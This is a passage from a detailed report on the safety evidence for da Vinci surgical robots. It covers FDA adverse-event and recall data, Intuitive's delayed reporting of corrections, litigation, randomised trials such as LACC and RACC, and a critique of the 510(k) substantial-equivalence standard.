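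| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as damaged cables and power faults | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 1 |

Reports of arcing were the most likely to be filed as injuries. About 17% were, compared with 8% of reports of falling pieces.

The fault interrupted the operation in 1,104 events, or 10.4%. Staff restarted the system in 3.1% of all events, switched to surgery without the robot in 7.3%, and postponed the operation in 2.5%, sometimes doing more than one of these. System errors and video problems accounted for 59% of the switches. In some of the interrupted operations, the safety system had shut the robot down as designed, but the team still had to finish by another method or postpone the operation.

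Reported deaths varied much more between specialties than reported injuries did. From 2007 to 2013, there were 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The injury rates were 91.0 and 71.5. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the death rate was higher in the first group because the operations are more complex and surgeons had less practice doing them with a robot. They had to estimate the number of operations in that group by subtracting the other specialties from the total, so the exact ratio between the groups' rates is uncertain.

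The annual number of reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Malfunction reports made up most of the excess. The rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed fairly level from 2007, averaging 83.4 per 100,000 operations. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013.

That jump probably reflects changes in reporting rather than a sudden deterioration in the robots. In 2012 Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery, which probably prompted more people to report. In November 2013 Intuitive published an analysis of the MAUDE data arranged by the date of each event. This is a fair way to handle late reports, which otherwise make the year they were filed look worse than it was,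 but it still misses events that nobody reported.

The causes are harder to establish. In the 86 death reports filed before 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reporters blamed the inherent risks of surgery for half of the deaths and staff mistakes for 7%. Nearly a third of the reports gave no usable explanation. Of 410 injury reports, 62% involved a device malfunction. In an earlier review of 50 gynaecological injuries and deaths, Manoucheri and colleagues attributed only 14% to technical failure.

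Single labels like these can mislead when an injury may have several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation ran very long, the gas that holds the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The failed part, the team's training and the surgeon's decision may all have contributed.

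### How much goes unreported

In 2013, Cooper, Makary and colleagues compared the FDA's data with federal court records and news stories to look for missing reports. The FDA had received 245 reports of deaths and serious injuries linked to da Vinci between January 2000 and August 2012. The researchers found five more cases that nobody had reported to the agency, according to Lowes (2013), in *Complications of Robotic Surgery Underreported*. Other cases had reached the agency late, after a major newspaper had covered them.

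Martin Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, told HealthLeaders Media that if 60% of such severe cases went unreported, many more routine complications probably did too. The 60% is weak evidence by itself, because if five cases made up that share, the sample was only about eight, and cases that reach a court or a newspaper are not typical. Makary argued more persuasively that 245 complications in over a decade seemed far too few for such a complex technology, given how many cases surgeons described to one another in private. He told the CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that the reporting system was "haphazard and inconsistent" and that the law behind it had "no teeth".

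Hospital studies also suggest that MAUDE is missing reports. Those that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in MAUDE. Hospitals may have counted minor faults that nobody had to report, which would explain some of the difference. The gap for complications is larger, but it is weak evidence of missing reports because most complications of surgery have nothing to do with the equipment. MAUDE held about 0.08 deaths and injuries per 100 operations, while the lowest complication rate in the published studies was 2%.

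The counts also depend on how researchers search for reports. Cooper and colleagues counted 71 deaths and 174 injuries up to August 2012. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 86 deaths and 410 injuries up to the end of that year. The extra five months probably do not explain why the second injury count is more than twice the first.

### Tip covers and the 2013 warning letter

The arcing problem shows that a manufacturer can know about a fault, and the fault can appear in individual reports, long before the regulator learns how the company responded. On da Vinci's electrocautery scissors, a thin insulating cover near the tip is supposed to keep the current where the surgeon wants it. If the cover tears or burns through, a spark can jump to nearby tissue, possibly where the surgeon can't see it.

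According to BioSpace's *FDA: Intuitive Surgical, Inc. Failed to Report Warning*, Intuitive received 134 complaints about tip covers and filed 83 reports with the FDA between January 2010 and December 2011. In October 2011 it wrote to customers with advice on using the covers and choosing the right electrical generator. The FDA treats such a letter as a "correction" if it is meant to reduce a health risk, and the company must report it within ten working days. Intuitive reported the letter on April 19, 2013, about 18 months after sending it, while an FDA investigator was inspecting its headquarters.

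The agency listed four unreported corrections in its *Warning Letter* (2013) of July 16:

| Problem | Letter to customers | Report to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Arcing through damaged tip covers, which had injured patients | October 2011 | April 2013 |
| Use in thyroid removal, for which the FDA had not cleared the robot | October 2011 | April 2013 |
| Inspecting cannulas (the tubes that instruments pass through), flushing instruments and moving the robot between buildings | October 2011 | April 2013 |
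| New limits on surgery through the mouth, including a warning against use in children | January 2013 | April 2013 |

Intuitive had learned of the first problem from complaints and injury reports, and it also knew of complaints about thyroid operations. The FDA had raised the same kind of reporting failure with the company in 2002 and 2008.

The investigator found another hazard in the files. Surgeons commonly cleaned the electrically powered scissors while the scissors were still inside the patient. Intuitive knew of this habit and had filed 82 reports of related injuries in 2010 and 2011. It had put a warning in the instructions, but could not produce documents showing that its engineers had addressed the problem in the design. A warning is a weak safeguard against a dangerous habit shared by many trained surgeons, and the FDA rejected the company's reply that it was enough.

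Another fault arose in the factory, where a device for testing da Vinci Si systems had been working incorrectly, so the tests may not have met electrical safety standards. Intuitive wrote to customers about the problem on July 15, 2013, the day before the FDA's warning letter, according to FDA recall records.

Intuitive's shares fell 12% to $371 in late trading after the warning letter, according to ODT's *Intuitive Surgical Shares Fall After FDA Warning* (2013). The FDA closed the matter on April 25, 2014, after deciding that the company had addressed the violations, as Hollis reported in *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections*.

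### Taylor v. Intuitive

Surgery can also harm a patient when the robot works properly, and such cases are less likely to appear in MAUDE. One of them led to a ruling on whom the manufacturer must warn.

In September 2008 a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done at least 80 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal surgeries, and the surgeon did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He survived with severe disabilities and died about four years later.

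The surgeon and the hospital settled. The trial judge dismissed every claim against Intuitive except failure to warn, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The state's Supreme Court threw out that verdict in February 2017 and ordered a new trial. Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, wrote for the majority that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The court also held that strict liability applied, so a jury could find the warnings inadequate without finding the company careless.

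Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but dissented, reasoning that Taylor's widow could not sue over a duty owed to someone else. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of the law. The surgeon had the warnings and operated anyway, but a hospital with the same information could have required more supervised operations or barred new users from taking difficult patients.

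Harrison let surgeons use the robot unsupervised after two operations. Experts at the trial said surgeons do not become confident with it until they have done 150 to 250. The FDA's Neil Ogden said they become comfortable with it after 12 to 18 patients, although the two estimates may refer to different operations and levels of skill.

### Reports and recalls up to 2026

The FDA groups da Vinci and several similar systems under the product code NAY. DeviceClearance's *INTUITIVE SURGICAL DA VINCI SURGICAL SYSTEM, MODEL ISI 1000* lists 102,169 reports under that code: 433 deaths, 7,927 injuries, 93,790 malfunctions and 19 others. The page is unofficial and draws on the agency's openFDA data service. Although it is about a single clearance from 2001, the figures cover every device with the code.

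That total is already out of date. The FDA's *TPLC* (Total Product Life Cycle) page lists more reports than that since 2021 alone:

| Year | Reports under code NAY |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,997 |
| 2022 | 5,727 |
| 2023 | 10,898 |
| 2024 | 12,872 |
| 2025 | 49,305 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 33,444 |
| **Total** | **114,243** |

The number of reports nearly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. The number of operations could not plausibly have grown that much, since hospitals have used the machine for 25 years. A change in what the manufacturer reports, as in 2012, seems more likely to explain the increase, though a real problem with one type of part could also produce a jump. The most common entry since 2021 is material that was split, cut or torn, with 43,315 reports. The patient had no symptoms or signs of harm in about 77% of all the reports. There were 943 reports of arcing and 214 of burns.

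The 433 deaths are hard to interpret without the number of operations performed. In the 2000 to 2013 data, there were about 8.3 reported deaths per 100,000 operations. At that rate, 433 deaths would correspond to 5.2 million operations, about 3.5 million of them after 2013. American surgeons performed 1.7 million in the seven years to 2013, and the annual number was climbing steeply, so they have very probably performed more than 3.5 million since. Reported deaths per operation have therefore probably fallen, but this calculation can't show whether surgery became safer or reporting of deaths got worse.

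Newer studies of MAUDE have the same difficulty. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) examined reports on the robot's staplers, which close and cut tissue such as bowel. The usual faults were general malfunction, failure to form a line of staples, broken pieces and misfiring. They attributed 31 of the more serious complications since 2014 to the staplers, but could not give a rate because they did not know how often surgeons had used them. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a recent review, attributes most instrument malfunctions in the 2010–2020 gynaecology reports to accessories rather than to the robot itself.

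Recalls are a better sign than adverse-event reports that someone has confirmed a fault, though a recall may involve only a letter or a repair. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Product Code NAY*, an industry guide, counted 246 recalls under that product code up to June 2026. It listed device design as the most common cause, with 67 recalls, followed by poorly controlled changes to manufacturing, with 41. It describes two waves, with 47 recalls in 2014 and 42 in 2024, the second largely because of staplers.

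Those waves may look bigger than they were, because the FDA can give each affected product its own recall number, so one fault in a family of staplers may produce a long list. The FDA's own page lists only two Intuitive recalls posted in 2024 and four in 2025, but 11 in 2026 by July 10. One of those 11 was in Class I, the category for faults that could well cause serious injury or death.

These recalls can take weeks or months to appear in the FDA's public records. Intuitive began one on November 7, 2025, and the agency posted it 87 days later, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026). *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) shows a 29-day delay for a recall that began on April 2, 2026.

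### What the reports can say about the clearances

MAUDE data cannot establish whether the FDA was right to find da Vinci as safe and effective as its predicates. The database has no matching group of patients who had the same operations without the robot, and Alemzadeh and colleagues state that their data cannot be used for that comparison.

The reports show which differences between da Vinci and hand-held instruments mattered. A hand-held grasper cannot stop with a system error or move without a command, though its working end may resemble that of a da Vinci instrument. These faults arise in the machinery between the surgeon's hands and the tissue, which is the "primary difference" named in the 2005 gynaecology filing.

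A larger trial before clearance might still have missed the worst of these faults. The 193 arcing injuries reported in the first 1.75 million operations amount to about one in 9,000. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 27,000 patients, with no such injury among them, to rule out a rate that high. If only one injury in ten was reported, the true rate was about one in 900, and the trial would still need about 2,700 patients. No company would run a trial of that size for a surgical tool, so the FDA had to depend on prompt reports after sale to catch rare faults, which made Intuitive's 18-month delay more serious.

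The high death rate in heart, chest, head and neck surgery is harder to interpret. It could mean that success in one kind of operation was a poor guide to safety in another, which would undermine the reasoning behind the later clearances. It could equally mean that these patients were sicker and would have died at the same rate after conventional surgery. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by comparing similar patients who had the same operation with and without the robot.

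## What did clinical trials find after the robots were in use?

Randomised trials, which assign patients to robotic surgery or an alternative by chance, are the surest way to find out whether a robot changes the result of an operation. Most of the large trials' results were published more than ten years after the FDA first cleared da Vinci for that type of surgery. In most of these trials, robotic surgery had about the same results as the alternative, and in a few it had better results. The worst result was in early cervical cancer, where keyhole surgery in general, with or without a robot, led to more recurrences and deaths than open surgery.

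### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

Surgeons treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, in which they remove the womb and cervix, the tissue around them, and the upper vagina. By 2017 American surgeons were doing about three-quarters of these operations through small incisions. *Survival after minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for early-stage cervical cancer* (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018) points out that they had adopted the method before there was high-quality evidence on survival.

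Some of the reassurance came from trials in a different disease, cancer of the womb lining, which had found fewer complications after keyhole surgery and equally good cancer results at five years, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*. The robot also helped keyhole surgery spread. Ordinary laparoscopy takes a long time to learn, and Salehi and Falconer (2025) write in *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard* that keyhole surgery for gynaecological cancers took off only after the FDA cleared da Vinci for gynaecology in 2005.

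In the LACC trial (Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer), Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues randomly assigned 631 women with cervical cancer to keyhole or open surgery (*Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, 2018). They set out to show that keyhole surgery was "non-inferior", meaning not worse than open surgery by more than a stated margin. Their main measure was disease-free survival at 4.5 years, the share of women alive without a recurrence. They would call keyhole surgery non-inferior if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of 7.2 percentage points or more.

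The trial's safety committee stopped recruitment in June 2017, before reaching the planned 740 women, because more women were dying in the keyhole group. *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) later reported the results with full follow-up. The table combines both reports with the event counts from Salehi and Falconer.

| | Keyhole surgery | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 319 | 312 |
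| Disease-free at 4.5 years, first report | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Disease-free at 4.5 years, final report | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Alive at 3 years, first report | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Alive at 4.5 years, final report | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| Recurrences, final report | 37 | 11 |
| Deaths, final report | 28 | 10 |

In the first report, disease-free survival was 10.6 percentage points lower after keyhole surgery than after open surgery (confidence interval 4.7 to 16.4). Keyhole surgery therefore failed the non-inferiority test and was also clearly worse than open surgery. The final survival figures imply about one extra death within 4.5 years for every 18 women who had keyhole surgery.

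Salehi and Falconer, who run a rival trial, accept that LACC has to set the standard of care for now, but doubt that 48 recurrences should settle the matter. The recurrences in the first report came from only 14 of the 33 hospitals. The organisers checked each surgeon's skill at keyhole surgery, but not at open surgery. The death rate in the keyhole group was six times that in the open group in the first report, but 2.7 times in the last. Trials that stop early often exaggerate an effect in this way. However, the estimate for recurrence, the main outcome, hardly changed.

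Nobody has established why keyhole surgery did worse. One suggestion is that the instrument surgeons use to move the womb spreads tumour cells. Another is that a cervical tumour can be exposed when the surgeon cuts the cervix away from the vagina, whereas a tumour of the womb lining lies inside the organ. If exposure is the reason, the operations for the two cancers differed in a way that affected survival, even though they were alike in most other respects.

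American surgeons largely went back to open surgery for radical hysterectomies. The share done by keyhole surgery fell from about 75% in 2017 to about 11% in 2022.

### How much LACC says about robots

Of the 289 women who had keyhole surgery in LACC, only 15.6%, or about 45, had it with a robot. NEJM Journal Watch reported similar results for robotic and ordinary laparoscopy, but 45 women are too few to support much of a comparison. If 86% of them were free of disease at 4.5 years, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 96%, nearly the figure for open surgery.

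Melamed and colleagues compared hospital records of women who had keyhole or open surgery. Most of the keyhole operations were robotic, so the study adds evidence about robots. The death rate was about 65% higher after keyhole surgery. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because surgeons had chosen the method for each woman, and the groups may have differed in ways the records did not show.

The European RACC trial is testing the robot itself, with 900 women with early cervical cancer assigned to robotic or open surgery. Its first results appeared in October 2026. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports complications during the operation, mostly minor, in 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group. By 30 days the complication rates were nearly equal, at 33.4% and 34.8%. Overall recovery was also similar.

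These results do not yet include cancer outcomes, because the investigators are still following the women for recurrence. RACC bans the instrument used to move the womb and sets standards for hospitals as well as surgeons, so its outcomes may be better than LACC's. The Intuitive Foundation paid for part of RACC. A North American trial, ROCC, is due to enrol 840 women and finish in August 2028, according to the GOG Foundation's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*.

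The RACC figures also show that a short trial can reveal little about a cancer operation. LACC, too, found no difference in complications up to six months after surgery, so a regulator who saw only those six months of data would have had no reason to object to keyhole surgery.

### Neutral and favourable trials

In other operations, patients did as well with the robot or somewhat better. Yaxley and colleagues (2016) ran the first large randomised trial comparing robotic with open prostate removal at a hospital in Brisbane. For rectal cancer, Jayne and colleagues published the international ROLARR trial in 2017, and Feng and colleagues published three-year results from the Chinese REAL trial in 2025. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) covers a smaller Korean trial.

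In 2018, Parekh and colleagues reported RAZOR, an American trial of bladder removal. The figures for iROC, its British counterpart, come from HealthDay's *Outcomes of Robotic, Open Cystectomy Compared in Bladder Cancer*. STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of four trials of surgery to remove the head of the pancreas.

| Operation | Trial | Patients | Compared with | Main result (robot first) |
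|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | Yaxley, 2016 | 326 | Open | Similar urinary and sexual function at 12 weeks |
| Rectum | ROLARR, 2017 | 471 | Laparoscopy | Switched to open surgery: 8.1% v 12.2%, a gap that chance could explain |
| Rectum | REAL, 2025 | 1,240 | Laparoscopy | Cancer back in or near the pelvis within 3 years: 1.6% v 4.0% |
| Rectum | Korean trial, 2026 | 295 | Laparoscopy | Alive at 5 years: about 92% in both groups |
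| Bladder | RAZOR, 2018 | 350 | Open | Alive without progression at 2 years: 72.3% v 71.6% |
| Bladder | iROC, 2022 | 338 | Open | Days alive and out of hospital in the first 90: 82 v 80 |
| Pancreas | Four trials pooled, 2026 | 745 | Open | Major complications: 34% v 32%; recovery about 2 days sooner |

REAL is the strongest evidence in the robot's favour. It was a large trial that followed patients for three years and compared the robot with ordinary keyhole surgery, so smaller incisions alone cannot explain the benefit. However, the surgeons were experienced, and the trial took place in one country. The Korean trial found no difference in survival, but it was much smaller and survival was not its main outcome.

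The nearly equal percentages in RAZOR make its result look more conclusive than it is. The investigators had decided to accept the robot if it was worse by less than 15 points, twice the margin in LACC. The confidence interval ran from 9.6 points worse to 10.9 points better, so the robot would have failed LACC's test. In iROC, the robot's clearest advantage was in blood clots, which affected 1.9% of patients after robotic surgery and 8.3% after open surgery.

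Robotic surgery tends to compare better with open surgery than with ordinary laparoscopy. Rychlik, Bedyńska and Querleu (2025) make this point about gynaecological cancer in *Correspondence on “Robotic radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer”*. They cite ROBOGYN-1004, a randomised trial that aimed to show fewer severe complications with the robot than with laparoscopy but did not. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Robotic-assisted laparoscopy increases endometrial cancer survival rates* reports a 2025 trial in cancer of the womb lining, in which overall survival was slightly better with the robot than with laparoscopy and survival without progression was the same. However, more patients in the robotic group developed lymphoceles, which are pockets of lymph fluid (18.8% against 8.2%).

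The favourable results also come from skilled teams. PORTAL, a trial of pancreatic surgery whose results were reported in 2026, took place in high-volume centres with credentialled surgeons. Patients recovered earlier after robotic surgery than after open surgery, but the robotic operations took 300 minutes instead of 270 and cost more, according to ReachMD's *Robotic Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy in the PORTAL Trial* (2026). A hospital where surgeons are still learning robotic surgery may not get the same results.

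### The FDA's cancer warnings

Four months after LACC appeared, the FDA warned patients and doctors that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating cancer. The FDA's *Caution When Using Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Women's Health* (2019) also says that the agency had generally judged the robots by whether complications at 30 days were comparable to those of other techniques. For a cancer use, the agency expected evidence on recurrence and survival over a much longer period.

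The warning accurately described LACC as a study of keyhole surgery with or without a robot. But an FDA (2019) press statement from the same day made the mostly laparoscopic trial sound like a trial of robots. It mentioned a report of possibly lower survival when surgeons "use robotically-assisted surgical devices instead of traditional surgery". Intuitive said confused surgeons had written to it, and the FDA later clarified its position on its website.

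The agency returned to the subject in August 2021, mainly because of allegations that surgeons were studying robotic mastectomy without its permission. In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), the FDA told researchers that they needed an investigational device exemption, which lets them test an uncleared use under supervision, and that they had to track recurrence and survival. It also said that the clearances for hysterectomy, prostatectomy and colectomy, all common cancer operations, were based on 30 days of follow-up.

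Shapiro and Mullen, lawyers who objected to the FDA's treating robots like therapies, called the 2021 warning unsupported because it cited no injured patients. The 2019 press statement had mentioned a small number of injury reports from cancer operations. But injury reports are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. When a tumour returns three years after an operation in which every instrument worked, the surgeon has no reason to report a device problem. LACC's investigators could detect the excess recurrences only by comparing two groups of patients.

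### Prostate cancer and the 2024 label change

In May 2024 the FDA let Intuitive relax the cancer precaution on its labels for one operation, prostate removal. The file, K240723, made no changes to the robots. The evidence was a study of insurance claims for 24,350 American men who had their prostates removed for cancer between July 2007 and December 2014 (FDA, 2024). Of these, 18,949 had robotic surgery and 5,401 had open surgery.

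Nobody had assigned the men to robotic or open surgery at random, so the analysts used propensity scores. They estimated each man's probability of having robotic surgery from his age, health, region, year of operation and other recorded factors, then compared men with similar probabilities. After five years, 96.13% of the robotic group and 95.65% of the open group were alive. The adjusted difference was 0.20 percentage points in favour of robotic surgery, with a confidence interval from 0.46 points worse to 0.86 points better. The study's non-inferiority margin was 2 percentage points.

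That margin was wide, because only about 4.35% of the men who had open surgery died within five years, and a 2-point increase would have meant nearly 50% more deaths. The worst case in the confidence interval was much smaller, at about 10% more deaths. The FDA also calculated that deaths missing from the records could have produced the result only if the completeness of the death records differed by more than 28% between the two groups.

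The study provides less evidence about cancer control. Prostate cancer usually kills slowly, and many men die of something else first, so five-year survival is an imprecise measure of whether the surgeon removed the tumour. The ten-year figures, which also slightly favoured the robot, are more reassuring. The published comparison of the two groups omits tumour stage and grade. It includes PSA, a blood marker that helps doctors judge the disease, but about 76% of the robotic group and 81% of the open group had no PSA result on file.

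The new label still carries the precaution that the evaluation did not cover cancer outcomes, "except for radical prostatectomy which was evaluated for overall survival". Recurrence and disease-free survival remain unevaluated for every operation, including radical prostatectomy.

The change came 23 years after the FDA first cleared da Vinci for prostate removal, and much of that wait was avoidable. The data included 6,043 robotic and 2,820 open operations from 2007 to 2009, so five-year results for those men existed by the end of 2014. By a rough calculation, those results would have been enough to estimate the difference in survival to within about 0.9 percentage points, precise enough to test for a 2-point margin.

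### A mastectomy clearance on short-term results

On December 15, 2025, the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a single-incision model, for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which treats or prevents breast cancer while keeping the nipple and most of the skin. The clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, includes a randomised trial, which is better evidence than the company provided for gynaecology in 2005. But the trial was very small, with 26 women in the robotic group and 27 in the open-surgery group.

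One woman in the robotic group and six in the open group had a serious adverse event, and all seven needed another operation. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The mastectomy averaged 128 minutes per breast with the robot and 85 without. One open case and no robotic cases had tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue.

The summary gives no recurrence or survival figures. Each group had 27 breasts with cancer, and by the rule of three, even no recurrences in 27 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%. The investigators will follow the women for five years. But they stopped enrolling early because the FDA had already cleared the device, according to the American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Robotic Reboot* (2026).

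Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026), in their *Citizen Petition*, asked the FDA to withdraw the mastectomy clearance until long-term cancer results are available. They say the agency removed its 2019 and 2021 warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation, and they want the warnings restored. They also argue that clearing a device during a trial weakens a company's incentive to complete such studies. The early end to enrolment supports this argument. No evidence so far shows that robotic mastectomy leads to more recurrences, but the FDA said in 2021 that trials of this operation must measure recurrence, and it then cleared the device before those results were available.

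### How large an earlier trial needed to be

It would not have taken an enormous trial to detect a harm as large as the one in LACC. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients who do well in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With LACC's first figures for disease-free survival, 96.5% and 86%:

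*n* = 7.84 × (0.0338 + 0.1204) ÷ 0.0110 ≈ 110

The study behind da Vinci's 2000 clearance, with 113 patients who had robotic surgery and 132 who had standard surgery, was about the right size to find the harm, but it covered the wrong operations. Investigators would have had to study radical hysterectomy, record recurrences and wait more than four years.

The figure of 110 depends on hindsight. If the true gap were only 4.7 points, the low end of LACC's first confidence interval, each group would need about 390 women. Detecting the difference in overall survival, 96.2% against 90.6%, would take about 305 per group. A company would also need more patients to prove its robot acceptable than to detect a large harm, which is why LACC's target was 740. And no one in 2005 could have known that cervical cancer surgery was the operation to worry about. The FDA would have had to ask for similar trials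 in several cancers, most of which would have found no harm.

### What such trials would have caught, missed and cost

If robotic surgery carries the same risk as laparoscopy, a premarket trial in cervical cancer with long follow-up would probably have detected an excess of recurrences as large as the one in LACC. It would probably have missed electrical arcing and other rare faults, as well as a survival difference of one or two percentage points. Trials with expert surgeons would also have missed much of the harm that beginners cause.

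LACC recruited about 70 women a year. At that pace, a trial with 110 women in each group would have taken three years to recruit and another four and a half to follow up. If it had begun when the FDA cleared da Vinci for gynaecology in April 2005, the results would have arrived in late 2012, more than four years before LACC stopped and also before the FDA added radical hysterectomy to the label by name in 2016.

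A general delay would have harmed patients in other specialties. If iROC's figures hold elsewhere, one bladder cancer patient in 16 avoids a blood clot by having robotic rather than open surgery. REAL's figures imply that about one rectal cancer patient in 42 avoids a recurrence in or near the pelvis within three years. The harm would have been smaller wherever surgeons could already offer ordinary laparoscopy. These benefits were also measured with later robots and practised surgeons, so patients in 2005 might not have had all of them.

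The FDA could have cleared the robot for benign gynaecological conditions and required a trial before clearing it for cancer. Surgeons could still have used it on cancer patients, because the agency does not regulate how doctors practise. But the company could not have promoted that use, which would have given it a reason to pay for the trial.

Recruiting patients would also have been easier before the method became popular. Ramirez recalled in The Cancer Letter's *Ramirez* that by the time LACC was enrolling, many women referred to MD Anderson, the Texas cancer centre where he then worked, were asking for keyhole surgery because their doctors had told them it was better.

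## Is substantial equivalence a sound test of safety?

The gaps in da Vinci's evidence came partly from the legal test. A company that files a 510(k) must show how its device compares with a predicate, but it may never have to show how often either one harms patients. Critics have objected to this since the 1980s, citing examples that include devices much simpler than a robot. Defenders reply that few cleared devices turn out to be seriously dangerous.

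### Comparison without measurement

The basic objection can be put as a sum:

risk of the new device = risk of the predicate + difference between the two

In a 510(k), FDA staff study the difference between a new device and its predicate. They generally accept the predicate's risk because that device is lawfully on sale. If there is no difference, the new device is exactly as dangerous as the predicate, whether that risk is low or high.

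The Supreme Court made much the same point in a case about a pacemaker. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Its manufacturer, Medtronic, had notified the FDA of the lead in October 1982, and on November 30 the agency found it equivalent to older leads. When Lohr sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that federal law blocked her claims, partly because the FDA had cleared the design.

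In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let a suit over a Medtronic pacemaker lead go ahead. The FDA had cleared the lead through its 510(k) process, and Justice Stevens repeated a lower court's view that this process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". The agency had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety, and its letter had warned Medtronic not to present the clearance as official approval. In the 1980s, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application.

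Stevens also explained why Congress exempted substantially equivalent devices from premarket approval. Without the exemption, companies already selling a device in 1976 would have had the market to themselves while newcomers went through premarket approval. On this account, substantial equivalence began largely as a rule about fair competition. The ruling left patients free to sue over the design of a cleared device, which gives manufacturers a reason to be careful that the review may not provide. In 2008 the Court held that premarket approval blocks most such suits.

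Bexis (2017), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, replies that the Court's description fits the process of the 1980s at best. In 1990 Congress wrote the "as safe and effective" standard into the statute and let the FDA ask for clinical data. Hall (2011), a law professor, told a Senate committee in *Written Statement* that the agency considers safety when it decides on a 510(k). Both are right about the law, and da Vinci's 2000 study shows that companies sometimes submit clinical evidence. But a device that is as safe as its predicate can still be unsafe if the predicate is unsafe.

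In 2011, two decades after Congress changed the statute, the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The FDA had asked the institute, then the health arm of the National Academies, whether the pathway protected patients and encouraged innovation. The institute's committee looked at how the first predicates had entered the system. Advisory panels had sorted types of device into classes after 1976, but nobody had assessed the individual devices.

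The committee also doubted that the comparison screened out many devices. About 15% of the Class II and Class III submissions that the FDA ruled on in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the agency found 99.5% of those equivalent, according to the National Academies. Companies may have withdrawn weak submissions before a ruling, so the true pass rate was probably lower. In a finding that bears directly on da Vinci, the committee reported that the process did not distinguish between devices cleared as tools and devices cleared for specific clinical uses.

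The committee advised the FDA to stop investing in the 510(k) and to gather the information needed to design a replacement, which Congress would enact. The new system would provide reasonable assurance of safety both before and after a device was sold. The committee named medical robotics among the technologies that needed detailed thought. It found the available data too poor to support a confident conclusion about cleared devices, but it did not say that they were generally dangerous. It saw no "public-health crisis", and it thought that long use gave some confidence in the older types.

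The FDA immediately rejected the main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said that the process "should not be eliminated", BioSpace's *FDA to Seek Public Comment on IOM Recommendations* reported. He added that many of the findings matched changes already under way, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. The main industry association also dismissed the report. Congress has not replaced the pathway.

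The committee's logic is hard to fault, but it matters more for some devices than for others. Doctors know a good deal about syringes from decades of ordinary use, even if no regulator ever tested the original, but in 2005 nobody had comparable knowledge of robotic hysterectomy.

### How small losses add up

The sum above covers a single comparison. In a chain of predicates, each device can pass on a loss of safety and the next can add to it. Suppose that the original device has a complication rate of *p*₀ and that each new device may be worse than the last by *d*. After *n* steps, the rate can reach:

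*p* = *p*₀ + *n* × *d*

If the original device has a complication rate of 4% and each new device can exceed its predicate's rate by half a percentage point, the tenth new device could have a rate of 4 + (10 × 0.5) = 9%. Each device would be nearly as safe as its predicate, but the tenth would have more than twice the original's complication rate.

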